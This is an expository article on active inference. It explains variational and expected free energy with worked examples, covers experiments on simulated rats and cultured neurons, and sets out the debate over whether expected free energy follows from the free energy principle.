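# Active inference: choosing actions by minimising expected free energy

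## What does active inference add to the free energy principle?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives, plans and acts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed it from the free energy principle, the claim that any system that persists can be described as minimising variational free energy, a measure of how poorly the system's model of the world accounts for what it senses. In active inference, an agent perceives by inferring what caused its sensations, and acts to bring about the sensations its model predicts. Its goals are prior preferences, a probability distribution that makes wanted observations likely. The agent picks the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, a score for the observations it predicts would follow. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists some twenty applications, including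 reading, eye movements, hallucinations and the video game Doom.

The principle alone leaves open what an agent computes. Active inference supplies an answer, and the answer can be wrong.

### A principle and a process theory

The free energy principle starts from the observation that a living thing can survive in only a small fraction of its possible states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) described this using surprise, the negative log probability of an observation, and argued that an agent that continues to exist must keep its average surprise low. They report that colleagues who first hear this tend to object that they should then shut themselves in a dark room. Friston and his co-authors reply that a dark room soon becomes surprising, because dehydration and low blood sugar set in.

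Later statements of the principle add a boundary, the Markov blanket, which consists of the sensory and active states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. Da Costa and colleagues explain that if a system persists and has such a boundary, one can interpret its internal states as encoding beliefs about what lies outside, and changes in those states as minimising variational free energy. These beliefs are probability distributions, and a system can have them without thinking.

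This claim is so general that it explains little about any particular brain. Friston makes the point in the preface to the theory's textbook, *Active Inference* (2022), written with Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo, where he says that being committed to natural selection does not help explain why he has two eyes or speaks French. Explaining such details requires a process theory, a specific, testable account of how a system carries out what the principle describes. Da Costa and colleagues also distinguish the principle, which follows from assumptions about living systems, from the process theory, which is a hypothesis about computations and biological processes in the brain.

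The distinction between the principle and a process theory matters most for experimental testing. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, concede that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so an experiment on neurons has little chance of refuting it. A process theory specifies a model, an update rule and the cells that carry out the update, and experiments can count against any of these.

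*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) separates active inference from the free energy principle, which writers often conflate. It treats active inference as the problem of inferring an agent's future sensations, which standard methods of approximate inference can solve without using expected free energy. One can therefore accept the principle and much of active inference while doubting that agents plan by minimising expected free energy.

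### Variational free energy

The process theory centres on a generative model, the agent's probability model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the sensation of warmth is an observation *o* and the temperature of the heat source is a hidden state *s*. The generative model is the joint distribution P(o, s), which factors into a likelihood P(o | s) and a prior P(s). The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o).

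To find its surprise exactly, an agent would have to add up P(o, s) over every possible hidden state, and in realistic models there are far too many. Exact Bayesian inference runs into the same sum, because the posterior P(s | o) equals P(o, s) divided by P(o). Variational inference, a standard technique in statistics and machine learning, replaces the posterior with an adjustable belief Q(s) and measures the gap between the two with the KL divergence. This is the average, under Q, of ln Q(s) − ln P(s | o). It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the distributions match. Writing E for an average under Q and substituting Bayes' rule gives

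KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)] + ln P(o)

The first term on the right is variational free energy, F. Rearranging, and remembering that the divergence cannot fall below zero,

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] ≥ −ln P(o)

Free energy is thus an upper bound on surprise, and it meets surprise when Q is the exact posterior. Unlike surprise, it is something the agent can compute, because the formula contains only its own belief and its own model. Splitting P(o, s) into likelihood and prior gives a second form:

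F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)] = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is how far the agent's beliefs have moved from where they started, and accuracy is how well they predict what it has observed.

An example shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose an agent believes the source is hot with probability 0.2, and expects to feel warmth 90% of the time if it is hot and 10% of the time if it is cold. The agent then feels warmth, which had a probability of 0.26 under its model, so surprise is 1.35. If the agent leaves its belief at 0.2, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, and F is 1.86. If it becomes certain that the source is hot, accuracy is nearly perfect but complexity is 1.61, and F is 1.71. If it updates its belief to 0.69, as Bayes' rule prescribes, F falls to 1.35, which equals the surprise.

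### From present free energy to planning

Changing beliefs cannot lower F below surprise, but action can lower surprise itself because it changes the observations. In 2009 Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that used gradient descent on free energy for both perception and action. It updated its beliefs to fit its sensations and acted to bring those sensations closer to what it believed.

They demonstrated it on the mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first reverse up the opposite slope to gather momentum. The agent had no reward signal and no estimate of the future reward available from each state. Instead, it learned what to expect from 16 training trials in an environment whose forces were designed to carry the car to the summit. The researchers kept the agent's own action switched off during these trials. When they moved the agent to an ordinary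 environment and switched action on, it drove the car along the kind of path it had learned to expect, even against a simulated wind.

The researchers had built the goal into the training environment, so the result is less free of goals than it sounds. The agent also did not plan. Its generative model contained no actions, and it responded to present prediction errors without comparing possible futures.

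*Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) introduced that comparison. Its agents score each policy (a sequence of actions) by its expected free energy, which covers both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) linked a similar scheme to neurons.

In their 2022 textbook, Parr and colleagues offer two routes into the theory. The "low road" starts from the idea that the brain infers the causes of its sensory input, and arrives at active inference as a workable approximation to that inference. It explains how an agent minimises free energy. The "high road" starts from self-organisation. To persist, an organism has to keep surprise low, and minimising free energy is a way to do so. The low road requires only that brains do approximate Bayesian inference, so the process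 theory could succeed even if the free energy principle turned out to have little content.

The book also gives a recipe for building models. The modeller decides which system to model, chooses a form for its generative model (discrete for decisions, continuous for contact with receptors and muscles), fills that model in, and specifies the environment that will produce the observations. In the preface, Friston says the main difficulty is finding a generative model that suits the animal or person in question, since existing software can handle the belief updating.

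Lundh (2026), in *Book review*, objects to the textbook describing bacteria as having beliefs about what is likely, since such beliefs seem to need richer representations than a single cell has. The objection is stronger against a process theory for bacteria than against the free energy principle, which requires only that an observer can describe the cell in those terms.

### The discrete-time model and its neurons

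Active inference usually plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent sees observations instead of states. Four arrays of numbers specify such a model. The 2017 article by Friston and colleagues illustrates them with a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. Food lies in the left or the right arm, a cue in the lower arm shows which, and the rat can move twice.

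| Part | What it holds | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of each observation, given each hidden state | Seven observations by eight hidden states (four locations, with food on the left or on the right). The cue settles where the food is; the centre gives no clue. The correct arm yields food with probability 98% |
| B | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Four actions, each of which takes the rat to one location. Once in the left or right arm, the rat cannot leave |
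| C | Log probability of each observation under the prior preferences | 3 for food, −3 for its absence, 0 for everything else |
| D | Belief about the initial state | The rat is in the centre, and food is equally likely on either side |

A, B and D describe how the world works. C describes what the agent wants, also as probabilities, so giving food a value of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable as a neutral outcome in the rat's model.

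Perception is then gradient descent on F. The agent repeatedly nudges its beliefs in the direction that lowers F, until no nudge lowers it further. With sₜ for the vector of beliefs about the state at time t, the downhill direction under a given policy takes the form of a prediction error:

εₜ = (ln A)ᵀoₜ + (ln Bₜ₋₁)sₜ₋₁ + (ln Bₜ)ᵀsₜ₊₁ − ln sₜ

The A term is the evidence from the current observation. The B terms are what the neighbouring states imply about this one, and D replaces the earlier neighbour at the first step, which has none. The agent subtracts its present log belief from the sum of these terms to get the error. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the error updates a running quantity v, and a softmax function converts v into probabilities. Because later states inform earlier ones, new observations also revise beliefs about the past. For example, once the simulated rat has seen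 the cue, it corrects its belief about the situation it started in.

Friston and colleagues map these variables onto neurons by treating the log probability of a state as the membrane potential of a neural population, and the probability itself as the population's firing rate. The softmax function becomes the curve that relates potential to firing rate. They treat prediction error as the postsynaptic current, which changes the potential, so when the error reaches zero, the current stops and firing settles.

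With these identifications, and an assumed new observation every 250 milliseconds, the simulated rat produced patterns that resemble known recordings, including place-cell activity (firing tied to a location) and a weaker response to a repeated stimulus. The researchers did not tune the model by hand to get these patterns, which counts in its favour. But they call the resemblance "at best metaphorical" and warn against taking their assignment of variables to brain areas too seriously. Their conclusion quotes a reviewer's suggestion that a good process theory should specify what it forbids, but they decline to do this for their own theory.

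Parts of the scheme are also optional. The update above treats beliefs about different time steps as independent once the policy is fixed, which tends to make the agent overconfident. Minimising free energy under the Bethe approximation instead yields a different algorithm, belief propagation. If neurons turned out not to follow the first update rule, a defender could adopt belief propagation without changing the free energy principle.

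### A test on cultured neurons

*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) compared the responses of cultured neurons with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In 2023, Isomura and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting how a culture would learn before looking at the data.

The researchers grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and the researchers mixed them into 32 inputs and delivered these as electrical pulses. Half the inputs followed the first source with 75% probability and the second with 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles telling two voices apart in a noisy room. Each culture received the same 256-second sequence in 100 sessions separated by rests, and many of the recorded responses became selective for one source or the other.

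To derive predictions, the researchers modelled each culture as a single-layer neural network whose cost function has the same form as variational free energy. In this model, firing corresponds to beliefs about the sources, synaptic strengths to beliefs about A, and firing thresholds to D. They fitted the model to the first 10 sessions, then calculated later synaptic strengths by descending the free energy gradient, without using further data. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted strengths stayed below 4% up to the final session, and the researchers could predict more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

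Another check compared a simulated network with drug-treated cultures. The network learned poorly when its prior put each source on 80% or 20% of the time instead of the true 50%. The living cultures likewise became significantly less selective when given bicuculline, which raises excitability, or diazepam, which lowers it.

A review of such work, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this the most direct evidence yet that cultured networks perform variational Bayesian inference. That seems fair, although the 4% figure deserves less weight than the 80% one. The researchers inferred synaptic strengths by fitting the same network model to the recorded spikes, rather than measuring them directly, so they were partly comparing the model with itself. Good predictions support the equations, but because the network's cost function is equivalent to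 the free energy, a physiologist could accept those equations without interpreting them as Bayesian inference.

The experiment did not test planning. The sources had no dynamics for the culture to learn, so the model needed no transition matrix B, and the perceptual update reduced to a softmax of (ln A)ᵀo + ln D. The model also had no preferences, actions or policies, and the pulses arrived in the same order whatever the neurons did. Expected free energy played no part in the predictions. Evidence that living agents choose actions by minimising it would have to come from experiments in which they can choose between actions.

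## How does an agent choose actions by minimising expected free energy?

Suppose an agent knows that food is either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. It can go left, go right, wait, or read a cue that points to the food 90% of the time. The agent can rank these options by expected free energy, written G, which scores observations it has yet to make, with lower values being better. Variational free energy cannot rank them because it scores beliefs against an observation the agent has already made.

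### Turning utilities into prior preferences

The agent's goals enter G as prior preferences, P(o | C), where C is the array that holds them. A modeller who starts from ordinary utilities U(o) can convert them with a softmax function:

P(o | C) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′)

The sum runs over all possible observations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active inference: demystified and compared* that only differences in utility matter, since adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged.

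Suppose food has a utility of 2, an empty side has −4, and the two cue readings and the blank that the agent sees while waiting each have 0. The exponentials of these five utilities add up to 10.41, whose logarithm is 2.343. Subtracting this from each utility gives log preferences of −0.343 for food, −6.343 for an empty side and −2.343 for each of the other three. The corresponding probabilities are 0.71 for food and 0.002 for an empty side.

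Modellers have a lot of freedom in choosing these numbers, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, complain that the field has paid hardly any attention to the choice. They compared four agents in a simple grid world, giving each a strong or a mild preference for the goal, with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

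### Two forms of expected free energy

For a policy π and a single future time step, the definition is

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s | C)]

Here E is an average over the states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows π. For a longer policy, the agent adds up G over the steps. The formula resembles variational free energy, but it also averages over observations, because they have not happened yet, and its generative model contains the agent's preferences.

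To see what G rewards, split the model into P(s | o) and P(o | C). The agent seldom has the exact posterior P(s | o), so the usual derivation puts the approximate posterior Q(s | o, π) in its place. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, state the assumption behind this step, which is that the agent's approximate inference will have succeeded. Then

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)]

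The first average is pragmatic value, the expected log probability of the policy's outcomes under the prior preferences. The second is information gain, the average KL divergence between what the agent would believe after the observation and what it believed before. So G is minus pragmatic value minus information gain. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the approximate posterior is not exact, the true G exceeds this by the expected divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors.

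Bayes' rule gives the other common form. The ratio of Q(s | o, π) to Q(s | π) equals the ratio of P(o | s) to Q(o | π), and substituting one for the other yields

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] − E[ln P(o | s)] = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain even for someone who knew the hidden state.

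Some versions define preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and risk then measures the difference between predicted and preferred states. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) treats the two versions as distinct cost functions. According to *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion and colleagues, 2024), the literature has never clearly settled which formula defines expected free energy and which ones follow from it.

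### Choosing between the cue and the food

For the hungry agent, the first form gives these scores. Small mismatches in the last digit come from rounding.

| Policy | Pragmatic value | Information gain | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cue | −2.343 | 0.368 | 1.974 | 0.37 |
| Wait | −2.343 | 0 | 2.343 | 0.26 |
| Go left | −3.343 | 0.693 | 2.649 | 0.19 |
| Go right | −3.343 | 0.693 | 2.649 | 0.19 |

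Going to either side would settle the question completely, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But half the time the agent would find nothing there, which it strongly dislikes. The cue is less informative, because it is wrong one time in ten, but the agent finds reading it no worse than waiting.

The last column comes from the rule for selecting policies:

P(π) = softmax(−G(π)/β)

The temperature β, here 1, sets how sharply the agent favours the best policy. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the probability of reading the cue from 0.37 to 0.73. An agent can sample from these probabilities or take the most probable action, as the simulated agents in *Sophisticated Inference* do.

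Suppose the cue reads "left". The agent now believes with probability 0.9 that the food is on the left. It goes left because that action has the lowest G, at 0.617, compared with 2.343 for waiting and 5.417 for going right.

The second form gives the cue the same score. The agent expects the two readings equally often, so the risk is 1.649, and the cue's unreliability adds an ambiguity of 0.325, for a total of 1.974. The ambiguity term stops the agent from valuing variety for its own sake. A cue that pointed left or right at random would have the same risk, but its ambiguity would be 0.693, making its total no better than that of waiting.

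Without information gain, the real cue and waiting tie at 2.343. Friston and colleagues saw a similar tie in a simulated maze, where a rat that scored actions by expected utility alone found the cue and its starting place equally attractive. When it happened to read the cue, it knew what to do next, but on some trials it stayed where it was.

Expected free energy measures utility and information in the same units, but the modeller still has to decide how many units an outcome such as a meal is worth. The scale of these utilities sets the balance between seeking preferred outcomes and seeking information. If the modeller doubles them all, the same information counts for half as much relative to utility.

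### Precision and dopamine

The inverse of β is the precision of the agent's beliefs about policies, roughly its confidence in what to do. In the scheme that Sajid and colleagues describe, the agent also infers β, using the update

β_new = β + (π − π₀) · G

Here π₀ gives the probability of each policy according to G alone, and π gives it after the agent accounts for its observations. If the observations shift probability towards policies with low G, the added term is negative, so β falls and precision rises.

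In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies used this kind of precision to explain the firing of dopamine neurons. On that proposal, a burst of firing means the agent has become more confident that it is on the way to what it wants. The better-known account is that dopamine signals an error in predicted reward. Unexpected good news would raise both the agent's confidence and the prediction error, so a burst that follows such news fits both accounts.

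### Why the agent leaves the dark room

In this example, waiting is like staying in a dark room, because the agent knows exactly what it will see. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in an article on the theory's 2022 textbook, sees the limited appeal of such a room as evidence that perception and action do more than reduce surprise.

Expected free energy explains why an agent that wants food would leave a dark room more exactly than Friston's early appeal to hunger and thirst. The room's predictability removes ambiguity but not risk, because seeing only darkness is a poor match for the agent's preferences. The agent would also learn nothing there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes the answer depend on the species, because a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

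*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes avoiding an empty environment, which preferences explain, from seeking out a new one, which information gain explains. Friston and colleagues separated the two by placing a rat in an unfamiliar maze of 64 squares, some of which gave mild shocks, and removing its preferences about location. Driven by information gain about which squares were safe, the rat visited nearly all of them in 64 moves. A rat without the information gain term made one move, returned to its starting square and stayed there.

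This answers the objection only if the preferences are suitable. If the blank had a utility above 0.368 in the food example, the agent would prefer waiting to the cue and would stay put. The theory can therefore describe either an animal that leaves the room or one that stays, depending on the preferences the modeller chooses.

### Do goals encoded as beliefs produce wishful thinking?

The agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.71. If this probability is a belief, it seems the agent should conclude that it will probably find food wherever it looks.

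G compares the agent's predictions with its preferences without merging the two distributions. The agent first uses its model of how the world behaves to predict what it will observe, then compares that prediction with its preferences. When it considers going left, it predicts an empty side half the time, even though its preferences give that outcome a probability near zero. The notation obscures this separation because, as Champion and colleagues point out, writers use P(o) for both the preferences and the model's predictions, which usually differ. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) avoids the confusion by calling prior beliefs about goals "goals".

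In some versions of the theory, an agent's preferences can still bias its beliefs. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that know which actions they have taken from agents that must infer them. An agent that must infer its actions judges which policy it has been following partly by how well each policy explains its observations and partly by each policy's G. When the observations are ambiguous, it leans towards believing that it has followed a policy that serves its goals, which biases its beliefs about where it is in the same direction. An agent that knows its own actions does not have this problem.

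Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, accept that active inference is wishful in a neutral sense, since agents seek out the observations they expect. They reply that those observations must also be available. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of coffee will keep registering a prediction error if there is no coffee. But they also allow that a biased belief can last as long as the agent's chosen observations don't contradict it. They argue that optimism, in the sense of overestimating the chance of good outcomes, often helps because it makes agents act and so miss fewer opportunities. Their reply is an argument against wholesale delusion, but it still allows a lot of selective evidence-gathering.

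To model an agent that believes something because the belief is pleasant, *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) adds preferences over the agent's own beliefs. The agent then weighs the appeal of a belief against a penalty for moving away from what it believed before.

### Planning over future beliefs

Looking one step ahead takes little computation, but k actions over a horizon of H steps give k to the power H possible policies. The simulated rat in the 2017 maze model, with four actions and two moves, had 16 policies to consider. With ten moves it would have more than a million, and the standard scheme keeps a running set of beliefs about hidden states for each one. Modellers can shorten the list in advance, but they are then deciding which policies the agent can consider.

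Another weakness of fixed sequences is that later actions cannot depend on what the agent learns. In the food example, "read the cue, then go left" scores 1.974 + 2.649, or 4.62, because the agent still considers both sides equally likely when planning. "Read the cue, then wait" scores better, at 4.32. The list does not include the sensible plan, "go wherever the cue points".

*Sophisticated Inference* puts it there. The name comes from economics, where sophistication means having beliefs about beliefs. For each action, the agent considers the observations that might follow, works out what it would believe after each one, and scores its next action from that new belief. The G of an action becomes recursive:

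G(now) = risk + ambiguity of the next step + average G of the step after

The average covers both the observations the agent might make and the actions it would then probably take. The recursion works like the Bellman equation of optimal control, but it runs over beliefs about states instead of the states themselves.

In the food example, suppose the agent has two moves, cannot leave a side once it has gone there, and takes its best option on the second move. That option has a G of 0.617 whichever way the cue points, so reading the cue now has a total G of 2.59. The total is 4.32 for waiting first and then reading the cue, and 5.99 for guessing. The probability of reading the cue rises from 0.37 to 0.80.

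Planning further ahead does not always improve results. Friston and colleagues compared rats that looked one and two moves ahead in a maze where, after the first few trials, the food was always on the left. Both read the cue at first. The rat that looked one move ahead was less sure of itself, so it stopped reading the cue and went straight for the food at trial 10, while the other did so at trial 16.

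The advantage appeared when the researchers made the cue mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The rat with the shorter horizon never left the centre, because a 95% reliable cue to two equally likely possibilities yields an information gain of about 0.49, less than the penalty. The rat with the longer horizon still read the cue, because it also took into account what the cue would make possible afterwards. In a larger maze with known shock locations, rats that planned fewer than four moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier near the target, while a rat that planned four ahead took the shortest path.

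Searching a tree of actions and observations also takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm abandons any branch whose probability falls below 1/16. This makes longer plans feasible, but the plan then leaves out the later consequences of unlikely outcomes, however bad they are. *On efficient computation in active inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) avoids the forward search by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the preferred outcome. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) makes the tree search more demanding by alternating between an agent's own actions and those of another agent.

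An agent can get this benefit without tree search. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built a maze in which a cue reveals the goal, but the agent then resumes from a random place, so the right move depends on where it lands. Over 100 episodes, agents that scored fixed action sequences achieved the best outcome 12% of the time, and sophisticated inference achieved it 95% of the time. An agent that used gradient descent on a joint distribution over future states and actions reached 98%. When the researchers stopped that agent's future actions from depending on future states, it still read the cue in every episode, but its success rate fell to 1%.

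All these agents replanned after each observation, so the important difference was whether the plan itself allowed for different responses to different discoveries. The researchers designed the maze to expose this difference, and the agents planned only three steps ahead. The experiment therefore explains why sophisticated inference works but does not show that either method would remain computationally feasible in a larger problem.

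### Extending information gain to models

An agent may also be unsure how its world works. If it does not know the entries of A, the array that links states to observations, G can include the information a policy would provide about them. In December 2025, Friston and colleagues added another term, which measures how much a policy's outcomes are expected to change the agent's beliefs about which whole model is right.

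They tested it on a puzzle in which the colours of three balls determine the correct answer. The agent could look at only one ball at a time and had 81 candidate rules. It needed 19.4 trials on average to find the right rule, against 28.5 for an agent without information gain about models or about the entries of A. This comparison removed both terms together, so the averages do not show how much the new one contributed. In one of 64 games, the agent settled on a wrong rule after six trials. They also supplied the candidate rules, and they applied the new term only to the next action, so the agent could not use it to plan a series of experiments.

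## Does expected free energy follow from the free energy principle?

Reinforcement learning researchers have often made agents explore by adding a bonus to the reward for gaining information. Defenders of active inference argue that their agents don't need this bonus, because curiosity comes from the same principle as perception. That argument depends on whether the free energy principle leads to expected free energy or to some other formula.

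### The argument by contradiction

Friston and his co-authors originally defended G with a reductio ad absurdum, which Millidge and colleagues set out as follows. According to the free energy principle, all of an agent's states change to minimise free energy, including the states that determine its policies. The agent also has a prior belief about which policies it will follow. If this belief did not favour policies that minimise future free energy, the agent would choose policies that fail to minimise it, which contradicts the assumption that the agent minimises free energy. So the agent must expect to choose policies with low future free energy.

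A reader who accepts every step still needs a formula for the free energy of future observations. Sajid and colleagues, who defend active inference, concede that the argument is heuristic and does not say how to construct this formula. They choose G because it produces both exploration and goal-seeking. That may be a good reason to use G, but it assumes that curiosity is valuable.

### The free energy of the future

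Millidge and colleagues set two requirements for the most direct extension of variational free energy to future observations. The extension must measure the divergence between a posterior belief and the generative model, so that minimising it improves the agent's inference. It must also be an upper bound on expected surprise, because under the free energy principle a system has to keep surprise low. Surprise here is relative to the agent's preferences, so its expected value is pragmatic value with the sign reversed.

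The formula they propose is the free energy of the future, or FEF:

FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P(o, s | C)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s | C)]

The formulas differ only in the first term. The FEF uses what the agent would believe about the hidden state after the observation, as variational free energy does, whereas G uses what it believes beforehand. The average difference between these two log beliefs is information gain, so

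G = FEF − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that G rewards curiosity because its definition includes a term for curiosity, and that minimising free energy into the future does not by itself require any exploration.

G also has trouble with the second requirement. Write "error" for the expected divergence between the agent's approximate posterior and the exact one. Then

FEF = expected surprise + error

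G = expected surprise + error − information gain

The error is never negative, so the FEF is always an upper bound on expected surprise, whereas G is one only while the error exceeds the information gain. Good inference shrinks the error and a curious agent seeks out information, so G will usually lie below expected surprise, and reducing G further can widen the gap.

An appendix to their paper examines attempts to derive G as a proper bound. One attempt starts from expected surprise and introduces the agent's belief before the observation. This gives the right expression inside the average, but the average treats observations and hidden states as independent. Reaching G requires assuming that they are independent, in which case observations reveal nothing about the world.

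A defender could reply that the gap closes in the long run, because an agent that explores eventually has nothing left to learn and its information gain falls to zero. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but point out that researchers justify ordinary exploration bonuses the same way.

### Does the FEF penalise information?

Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that an FEF agent avoids information. They split the FEF in the same way as variational free energy, into accuracy and complexity:

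FEF = −E[ln P(o | s, C)] + information gain

Information gain now raises the quantity the agent minimises, but the accuracy term also depends on the policy and can cancel that increase. The hungry agent from the previous section, which can read a cue, wait or go straight to one side, illustrates this. The figures below come from applying the formulas to that example, with preferences over observations and an exact posterior, and are not from Millidge and colleagues. The last column is for the FEEF, a second proposal by Millidge and colleagues, which the next subsection explains.

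| Policy | G | FEF | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cue (90% reliable) | 1.974 | 2.343 | 1.649 |
| Read a cue that points at random | 2.343 | 2.343 | 1.649 |
| Wait | 2.343 | 2.343 | 2.343 |
| Go left or right | 2.649 | 3.343 | 2.649 |

The FEF scores the reliable cue, the random cue and waiting equally, so this agent is indifferent to information.

The penalty appears if the modeller builds preferences into the biased model differently, by combining the agent's ordinary predictions about hidden states with a likelihood that makes preferred observations probable in every state. The FEF of the reliable cue then rises to 2.343 + 0.368, or 2.711, and the agent prefers to wait. But in that model G is 2.343 for both options, so G no longer favours seeking information either.

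Millidge and colleagues argue that the FEF punishes exploration and G rewards it, but they split the biased model differently for the two. In any single model, the FEF and G differ by exactly one information gain. The paper's main point still holds, since G by construction favours exploration more than the FEF does. However, the FEF actively discourages exploration only under some ways of encoding preferences.

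### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep the curiosity and give it a better foundation. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts match what it wants. Their free energy of the expected future, or FEEF, is the KL divergence between an unbiased model of what will happen and a biased model of what the agent would like to happen:

FEEF(π) = E[ln Q(o, s | π) − ln P(o, s | C)]

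Unlike G, the FEEF reduces to variational free energy once the agent has made an observation, provided the agent has no preference for a present different from the actual one. The same formula can then serve for both perception and planning, and Millidge and colleagues suggest one could even argue that the free energy principle mandates the FEEF.

The FEEF contains the same information gain term as G, and "Whence the Expected Free Energy?" infers that the two kinds of agent will explore identically, but the table contradicts this. The FEEF equals G minus ambiguity, so it also rewards observations that are unpredictable even when the hidden state is known. In the food example, making the cue less reliable lowers the information gain and raises this second reward by the same amount, so the agent is as likely to read a broken cue as a working one.

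In a footnote, Sajid and colleagues reply to Millidge and colleagues that the alternative subtracts ambiguity from G, and that the resulting agents are less averse to ambiguity and do not seek information. They keep the ambiguity term because, they say, active inference is about curious agents. The formula they describe is the FEEF, so they do not answer the argument about the FEF. Their criticism is roughly right for the FEEF, although a FEEF agent does prefer the cue to waiting. It prefers the cue because the readings vary, whether or not they are informative.

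Millidge and colleagues say that their results are not a direct argument against using G as an objective. They leave open which formula, if any, the free energy principle requires. They also restrict their conclusions to discrete-time models, and allow that curiosity might have a principled origin in the continuous-time physics from which the principle came.

### Epistemic priors

If G is not the variational free energy of an ordinary model, it might be that of an enlarged one. De Vries and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in 2025. They start with a generative model that includes unknown parameters θ, multiply it by the agent's preferences over states, and then multiply it by three further factors that they call epistemic priors:

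- a factor for policies, exp(entropy of the predicted states), which favours policies that keep many future states open
- a factor for states, exp(−entropy of the observation given the state), which favours states with predictable observations
- a factor for pairs of observations and states, exp(information gained about θ), which favours observations that teach the agent how its world works

The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then

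F = average G of the policies + complexity

Complexity here is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the original model, which lacks the added factors. An agent that minimises F therefore favours policies with low G but also avoids policies that would force its beliefs far from that model.

Whether this derives curiosity or inserts it depends on where the three factors come from. In the proof, de Vries and colleagues subtract G from the free energy and choose the factors that cancel the remainder. In the 2026 journal version, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries say that the priors do not encode intuitive prior preferences but are "constructed so that" the free energy yields G. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference produces, whereas a prior normally states what an agent believes before inference. The algorithm therefore has to search for beliefs that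 are consistent with the priors those beliefs imply.

The same method works for other objectives, because multiplying a model by exp(−cost) adds any chosen cost to its free energy. The theorem therefore shows that planning with G is compatible with minimising variational free energy. It does not explain why an agent should have these priors, so the modeller has assumed the agent's curiosity by choosing them.

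In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that the epistemic priors amount to adding a few entropy terms to the free energy of the original model. In their account, designing a planning method means choosing a generative model, a role for each variable and a set of entropy corrections, and what is specific to active inference "lives entirely in the last". They also find that proper planning needs a further correction besides the epistemic priors, which comes from work on planning outside active inference. Without it, the agent can count on lucky events that its actions do not bring about.

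### What the added terms do in practice

De Vries and colleagues reported no simulations in 2025. In the journal version, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested the priors in a T-shaped maze with a cue that reveals the location of the reward. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always read the cue and found the reward. Two agents without them never read the cue, and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time. In a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, it succeeded 89% of the time both with the priors and with only the planning correction. It came across the key and the door as it moved around, so it had little need to seek information for its own sake.

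Nuijten and colleagues removed the terms in stages, using three grid worlds and 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross ice with hidden holes, and can use a move to make its sensors almost exact from then on. In RockSample, the agent can check rocks of unknown quality from a distance, sample them for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among hazards that it can detect only through noisy signals in neighbouring squares.

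| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with no corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning for reward | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning to minimise risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier scheme with epistemic priors, but no reward for learning θ | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Planning with full G | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

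In RockSample, only the agent with full G checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The others went straight to the exit, because sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average. The earlier scheme does well in Frozen Lake, where scanning leads to states with clearer observations, but fails in the other two worlds, where a check or scan affects a single reading and is useful only for revealing the layout.

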